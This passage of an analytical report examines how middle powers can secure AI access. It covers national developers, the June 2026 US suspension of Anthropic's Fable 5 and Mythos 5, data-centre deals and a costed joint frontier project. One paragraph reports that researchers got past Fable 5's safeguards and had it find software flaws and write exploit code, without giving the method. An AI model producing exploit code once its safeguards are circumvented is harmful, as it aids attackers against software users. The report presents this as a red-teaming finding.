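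This option is worth less to countries that build quickly. A country with the American construction time of 24 months could start in July 2028 and still open in July 2030. Governments can also speed up construction in an emergency, as Germany did in 2022 when it built terminals for liquefied natural gas within ten months. A site planned too early may also not suit later chips, which tend to need more power and cooling in the same space.

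### National developers so far

France has the strongest record among the middle powers. Its developer Mistral was about eight months behind the frontier in May 2025, and ASML invested €1.3 billion in it that September. France therefore has a working developer with an industrial backer, but that developer does not compete with the leading group.

In August 2025 South Korea's government picked five teams to compete at building models from scratch, and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages. In January 2026 it dropped two, including the internet company Naver, whose model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Requiring teams to build from scratch protects independence, but it also denies them one of the main advantages of starting late, building on what others have released.

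The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B in May 2023, and the model led a widely used ranking of open models until Meta released Llama 2 that July. The lead lasted only two months, although the institute's researchers kept their experience. The country has since become more important as a host for American data centres.

Japan's government has paid for computing time for domestic developers since 2024, but it has committed far more to the chipmaker Rapidus. The EU has emphasized compute. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion. At Leicht's prices, that money would buy roughly 350,000 chips, or 50,000 per site. OpenAI's Abilene site was already running about twice as many chips in December 2025 as each gigafactory would have. Leicht cites the gigafactories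 as a good idea that the Commission watered down.

None of these efforts has produced a frontier model, and Leicht doubts that a country should pay much for anything less. A follower has little to copy if the United States restricts the best models, and can import a better model if access stays open. In his essay on imports, he adds that a weak national champion can do harm, because governments are tempted to force their own offices and companies to use it. He also fears that politicians who have funded one will keep waiting for results instead of changing course.

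That dilemma leaves out short or partial cut-offs, in which a model eight months old would be much better than none. Leicht accepts this elsewhere, where he suggests that European allies could share a developer such as Mistral as a fallback. He also favours limited support for followers as long as it does not hinder imports. The benefit would last only while the follower kept training new models, since models from 2026 would soon be obsolete.

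### Starting small and specialised

A national developer can also aim at one field. Leicht calls Germany's Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, "narrow champions" with talent worth having. A specialised developer needs fewer chips than one that tries to match Claude or GPT at everything, and it can sell a product sooner. Its engineers also get practice gathering data, training models and serving customers, so the country gains know-how even if the company stays small.

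Specialisation suits countries whose industries hold data that outsiders cannot get. A carmaker's records of failed parts, for example, are not on the web for an American company to collect. But general models may keep improving until they can do the specialist's work. A specialist's lead probably lasts as long as its data stays private and switching is expensive for its customers. That could be many years in machine tools and only months in ordinary translation.

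*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible AI markets. In one, "Specialized Frontiers", scale matters less and many separate frontiers replace the single one. A small start would be a good first step in that market. In another, "Big AI", each generation of models needs more compute, private data and capital than the last, and only the largest technology companies can compete. A small start there would give a country skills and perhaps a profitable business, but would not let it compete with those companies.

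### The June 2026 cut-off

For most countries, access to American models matters more than any model they could build, and in June 2026 they learned that they had little control over that access.

Anthropic had been sharing Mythos Preview since April with the companies and agencies in Project Glasswing, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Around the start of June, Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). After weeks of negotiation, it also offered access to the EU, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

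On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

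The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company later found weaker models could do the same, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding, but if it is right, the order cut everyone off from a leading model and denied foreign attackers very little.

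The government relented in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The same day OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for this limit and the company had told officials who the partners were. Bloomberg counted 20 partners, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

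| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions | A small group of partners |
| From 1 July | Public, worldwide | US institutions, with talks under way about foreign partners | A small group at first, with wider release planned |

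Some later accounts say only foreigners lost access to the models, while others describe a complete shutdown. Both are right, since the order named only foreign nationals but Americans lost access too. Chatham House puts the shutdown a day after the order, but Anthropic's statement is dated the same day as the order. Anthropic wrote on 1 July that access to both models was restored. For Mythos 5, this seems to have meant access for only a set of American organisations, because the day before, the company was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

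SC Media UK reports that Fable 5 returned only after nationality checks were introduced, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention any. In it, Anthropic promises access to users globally and describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic is more likely to be right about its own product. OpenAI's case also differed legally from Anthropic's, because Anthropic received an order and OpenAI says it received a request, but the result was the same for foreign customers.

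The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government treated a model itself as a controlled item and remote use of it as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power to control such access. An American customer with developers in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the law. Unless the courts agree, which would make a sudden cut-off harder for a future government, every country that uses American AI over the internet is at risk of losing access suddenly.

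### Whose investments would have helped

No ally's investments earned it an exemption. Britain had close intelligence ties with the United States, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. A New Statesman (2026) article judged Britain better placed than the EU because its membership of the Five Eyes intelligence group could put it in the top tier if Washington ever ranked its allies. But TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* cited reports at the time that the Trump administration would not heed British pleas for access. The EU discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with American officials but got no commitment.

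The Netherlands has ASML, but its citizens lost access like everyone else. South Korea makes much of the memory in AI chips, yet Semafor reports that one source of American concern was a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. The UAE was hosting a large OpenAI project. The United States wanted something from each of these countries, but none of these assets protected their access when officials acted within days on a domestic security worry.

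This kind of leverage works slowly. If the Netherlands had stopped exporting lithography machines on 13 June, chip production would have suffered months or years later, long after Fable 5 was back. Control of part of the supply chain is better for preventing a lasting restriction than for ending a sudden one. The Dutch hold could last a long time, because China is still far from a commercial EUV machine. Chatham House, in its paper on strategies for middle powers, therefore recommends that countries with an existing industrial strength specialise in one part of the supply chain.

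Only a model outside American control could have protected a country immediately. France could have turned to Mistral, and any country with enough chips at home could have run Kimi K2.7. Few users needed either model, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still on sale and were probably better. A domestic developer would have been worth much more if the order had covered every recent American model or had lasted a year.

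### Trading data centres for access

A country can try to secure access in advance by offering something in exchange. Leicht says such a deal would have to cover three risks: the supplier might raise its prices, reduce supply when computing power is short, or cut the customer off. Being able to switch suppliers is enough to deal with high prices, and having several sources of compute, some of them domestic, helps with a shortage. A country cannot store AI capability for an emergency as it can oil. To prepare for a complete cut-off, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive uses, contracts with developers to run models there, and a fallback model.

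The UAE's agreement with the United States is the largest example of trading compute for access. Under a plan announced in May 2025, the UAE would host a five-gigawatt campus with American partners and invest in data centres in the United States. In return, it would get advanced chips that Washington had been reluctant to license. The agreement has given the UAE a place in the American buildout, but the chips still need American export licences, so the United States can slow deliveries at any time. Britain's technology agreement with the United States, which Leicht thought pointed in the right direction, has stalled.

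Some Europeans want a similar trade, offering land, fast permits and cheap power. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) objects that Europe would be subsidising American companies to build there and would become more dependent on them. June's events give her a strong argument, because the order applied wherever the machines were. A data centre in Europe running an American company's private model would have had to stop serving foreigners.

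The host country would still have bargaining power afterwards, because the company could not move the building or its power supply. The important term in the agreement is therefore ownership of the chips. If the country owns them, or has a right to use them when the foreign model goes offline, it can run an open-weight model on them the same day. If it has offered only tax breaks and electricity, it may get jobs and local investment but little protection.

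### A joint frontier project for $500 billion

Leicht has also worked out what it would cost a coalition to build its own frontier developer. He proposes starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with the United States. A private-style company would do the research, and governments would supply most of the money and own the result, as they did with Airbus.

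| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres to house them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing developers | $25 billion |
| Supercomputers and rented compute until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
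| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

These items add up to $486–511 billion. Spread over four years, that is about half a percent of the coalition's annual economic output, so the countries could afford it if they wanted it enough. Leicht calls the figures rough and says his chip numbers could be off by a lot. Some of his other figures are loose too. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but those salaries would total only $3–5 billion over four years.

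The compute estimate may instead be too low. Three million chips would be about 750,000 a year, or 13 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. If their mix matched Nvidia's current one, they would equal about 12 million H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and would reach 12 million by about May 2027 if it kept growing 4.1-fold a year. A coalition that finished its purchases in 2030 would then be about three years behind in compute. The gap could be smaller, because later chips would be better and OpenAI's growth will probably slow, but a project that met its target exactly could still fall well short of the frontier.

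American officials could easily stop the project, because Nvidia designs most of the chips and the legal powers to restrict them already exist. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond to a chip ban by withholding lithography machines and raw materials, giving Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for a settlement. He admits that this is very risky, since it uses up the coalition's best leverage on one project. The United States could also offer a single member generous terms to leave. To discourage that, he would have the members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure.

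The project would also have to hire from the leading companies and rent American AI agents at first, and both may get harder. Leicht thinks it could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if all went well, but he expects that model to help for only about three months. After that, the company would need revenue or further subsidies to build the next one, so paying the four-year price doesn't guarantee that it could keep competing.

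In his essay, Leicht offers a plan for middle powers to build their own frontier models together, both as a serious blueprint and as a demonstration of why it will not happen. He still prefers access deals in most circumstances, and would choose the project only if frontier AI became decisive and the United States became too unreliable to depend on. Tom Reed's introduction to an interview with Leicht leaves out this ambivalence and presents him as thinking that middle powers should build the models.

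RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI's rapid advance will frustrate countries that seek independence, and that the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is more hopeful about partial independence. It proposes that middle powers commit to buying from one another so that their companies have dependable customers, and warns that long development times make delay especially dangerous. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines sovereign AI to include influencing and deploying the technology as well as developing it. By that definition, a country can gain some sovereignty without a frontier model.

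### Which investment pays in which world

Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the size of the frontier premium (the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives), and that nobody can predict either. These two factors give four possible worlds, which the table applies to the investments discussed above.

| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Investments that pay best | Investments that pay worst |
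|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A hold on the supply chain, and sites that the leaders need | A fast follower |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Bargaining power, and possibly a joint frontier project | Reliance on open models |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Trained people, rapid adoption, and chips to run open models | A joint frontier project |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adoption and specialised models | Large early purchases of chips |

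In Chokepoint World, one company or a few develop systems that others can't copy, and the United States has the ability and the motive to restrict access to them. A country would then need something the United States could not do without. A joint frontier project would be most valuable in this world but also least likely to succeed, because the frontier would be advancing fast and the United States would be most inclined to block the project. It would be more likely to succeed under Tiered Access, where slower progress would give the coalition time to catch up.

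When the premium is small, owning a frontier model matters much less, because a cheap or open one does nearly the same work. If progress is also fast, the country has to change its offices, factories and schools quickly or lose business to others that do. Leicht and Ball see this adaptation as a race that middle powers can lead. If progress is slow, the country can let others make the early mistakes.

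Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every case, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. They cite Taiwan's early investment in chips and China's in electric vehicles as bets that succeeded. But those examples were chosen in hindsight, and a country can't easily create a new ASML. Their advice is most useful to countries that already have a strong supplier and could lose it through neglect.

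The value of frontier AI to a country may also vary by field. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that national plans may depend on which uses need frontier models and which need only "good enough" AI. In 2026 the frontier's advantage was already large in hacking, where Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models, but small in everyday conversation. A health ministry could therefore run an open model on a few thousand domestic chips, while the same country's cyber defenders still needed a dependable agreement with an American company.
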